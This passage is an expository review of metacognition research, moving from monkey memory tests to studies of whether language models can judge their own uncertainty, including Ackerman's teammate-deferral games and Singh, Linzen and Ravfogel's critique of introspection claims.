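| Memory, with the option shown before the test | 6 | Yes overall, but the hardest and easiest did not differ reliably |

The monkeys failed the first transfer test and succeeded only after practice with several tasks. Brown suggests that the first new task may have surprised them, or that they needed varied experience to learn what declining was for. Similarly, larger sets of pictures helped pigeons and monkeys with the same/different rule.

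The memory tests are the strongest evidence, because the same four pictures appeared on every trial and so gave no clue to how difficult it was. In the last test, the monkeys also had to decide whether to take the test before they saw the pictures, so they could not use their hesitation over the choices as a cue. But they could still use the length of the delay. In 20 earlier training sessions, long delays had made food less likely, so the monkeys might have learned to decline after a long wait. An experimenter could exclude this by comparing accepted and compulsory trials with the same delay.

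### Language models that may pass a question to a teammate

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a task of this kind to models that process images and text, and to programs that learn from rewards. They found "some limited evidence" that the systems took their uncertainty into account.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested 17 language models in a game. The prompt showed the model how well a teammate had done on a set of questions. For each new question, the model could then answer or pass it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them. Suppose the teammate gets 50% right, and the model would get 80% right on half of the questions and 20% on the other half. Either would score 50% alone. If the model passes only its weak half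 to the teammate, the team scores (80 + 50)/2 = 65%.

Ackerman had recorded which questions each model got right by itself. Many models passed on more of the questions they had got wrong, but they might have been recognising the kind of question people find hard. He therefore calculated how strongly a model's earlier accuracy predicted its decisions after allowing for topic, question length and other visible features, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest value for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, and few models showed a reliable effect on all four.

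Accuracy is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be unsure and still answer correctly. For models that output the probabilities of their possible answers, Ackerman instead measured confidence by how evenly those probabilities were spread, and the best result rose to nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

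Some of the failures may have come from a bias against passing. OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have, and some models rarely deferred even to a teammate who had made no mistakes. The models also gave a different answer than in the earlier test to nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so their confidence during the game may have differed from their confidence in that test.

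In a second game, Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for another. A model that could anticipate its own answer would know what to avoid. Because models sometimes change their answers anyway, he ran a version that said only that the first answer had been lost. If a model changes a share *n* of its answers in that version and *g* in the game, its score is

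(*g* − *n*) / (1 − *n*).

The best models scored about 0.5, the score of a model that changes 20% of its answers in the first case and 60% in the second. Three OpenAI models did well, and random choices, implausible answers or added randomness could not explain their results.

Most of the questions in both games came from public tests, so the models may have seen them in training. Ackerman acknowledges that companies might also have trained models to recognise which types of question they are bad at. The models' weights were fixed, so playing the games could not train them, but the prompts for the first game contained feedback on earlier questions. Ackerman's allowance for visible features is the closest equivalent to Brown's attempts to exclude public cues.

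Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such cues can explain other evidence that models monitor themselves. In an experiment by Ji-An and others, a language model saw sentences labelled according to its own internal activity and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words as they entered the model, before any further processing. The classifier did about as well as the model, so the model didn't need access to its own activity to predict the labels.

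They found the same with labels that recorded whether a model favoured its stored knowledge or a contradictory claim in the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 predicted one set of these labels with 48% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the names of two things in the claim reached 57%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 42%.

Singh and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with labels that had no connection to the meaning of the sentences. The models did little better than always choosing the most common label. This control is less conclusive, because monitoring an arbitrary pattern of activity may be harder than monitoring a meaningful one. A person who can tell when she is angry probably could not report the activity of a random set of her brain cells.

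The third experiment Singh and colleagues examined was Lindsey's, in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activity alone but put something odd in the prompt, such as an instruction to be obsessed with a topic. The models they tested could not reliably tell an odd prompt from altered activity. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting whether it was in the prompt or in their internal activity.

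These criticisms apply to Ackerman's games only by extension. He controlled for a list of visible features and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. But a classifier trained on the full text of the questions might find cues missing from his list. If it could predict a model's mistakes as well as the model's own decisions to pass do, there would be no need to suppose that the model was using private information.

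Singh and colleagues would still not count a better result as introspection in the strong sense. They reserve the term for a separate process that monitors the model's other processing, and think that researchers can establish this only by looking inside the model. Visible cues would be enough for someone who just wants a model to pass on the questions it would get wrong, if the cues remained reliable on new kinds of question. But in Ackerman's first game, nearly 30% of the features that predicted a model's decisions pointed the wrong way. Several models, for example, passed on more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.
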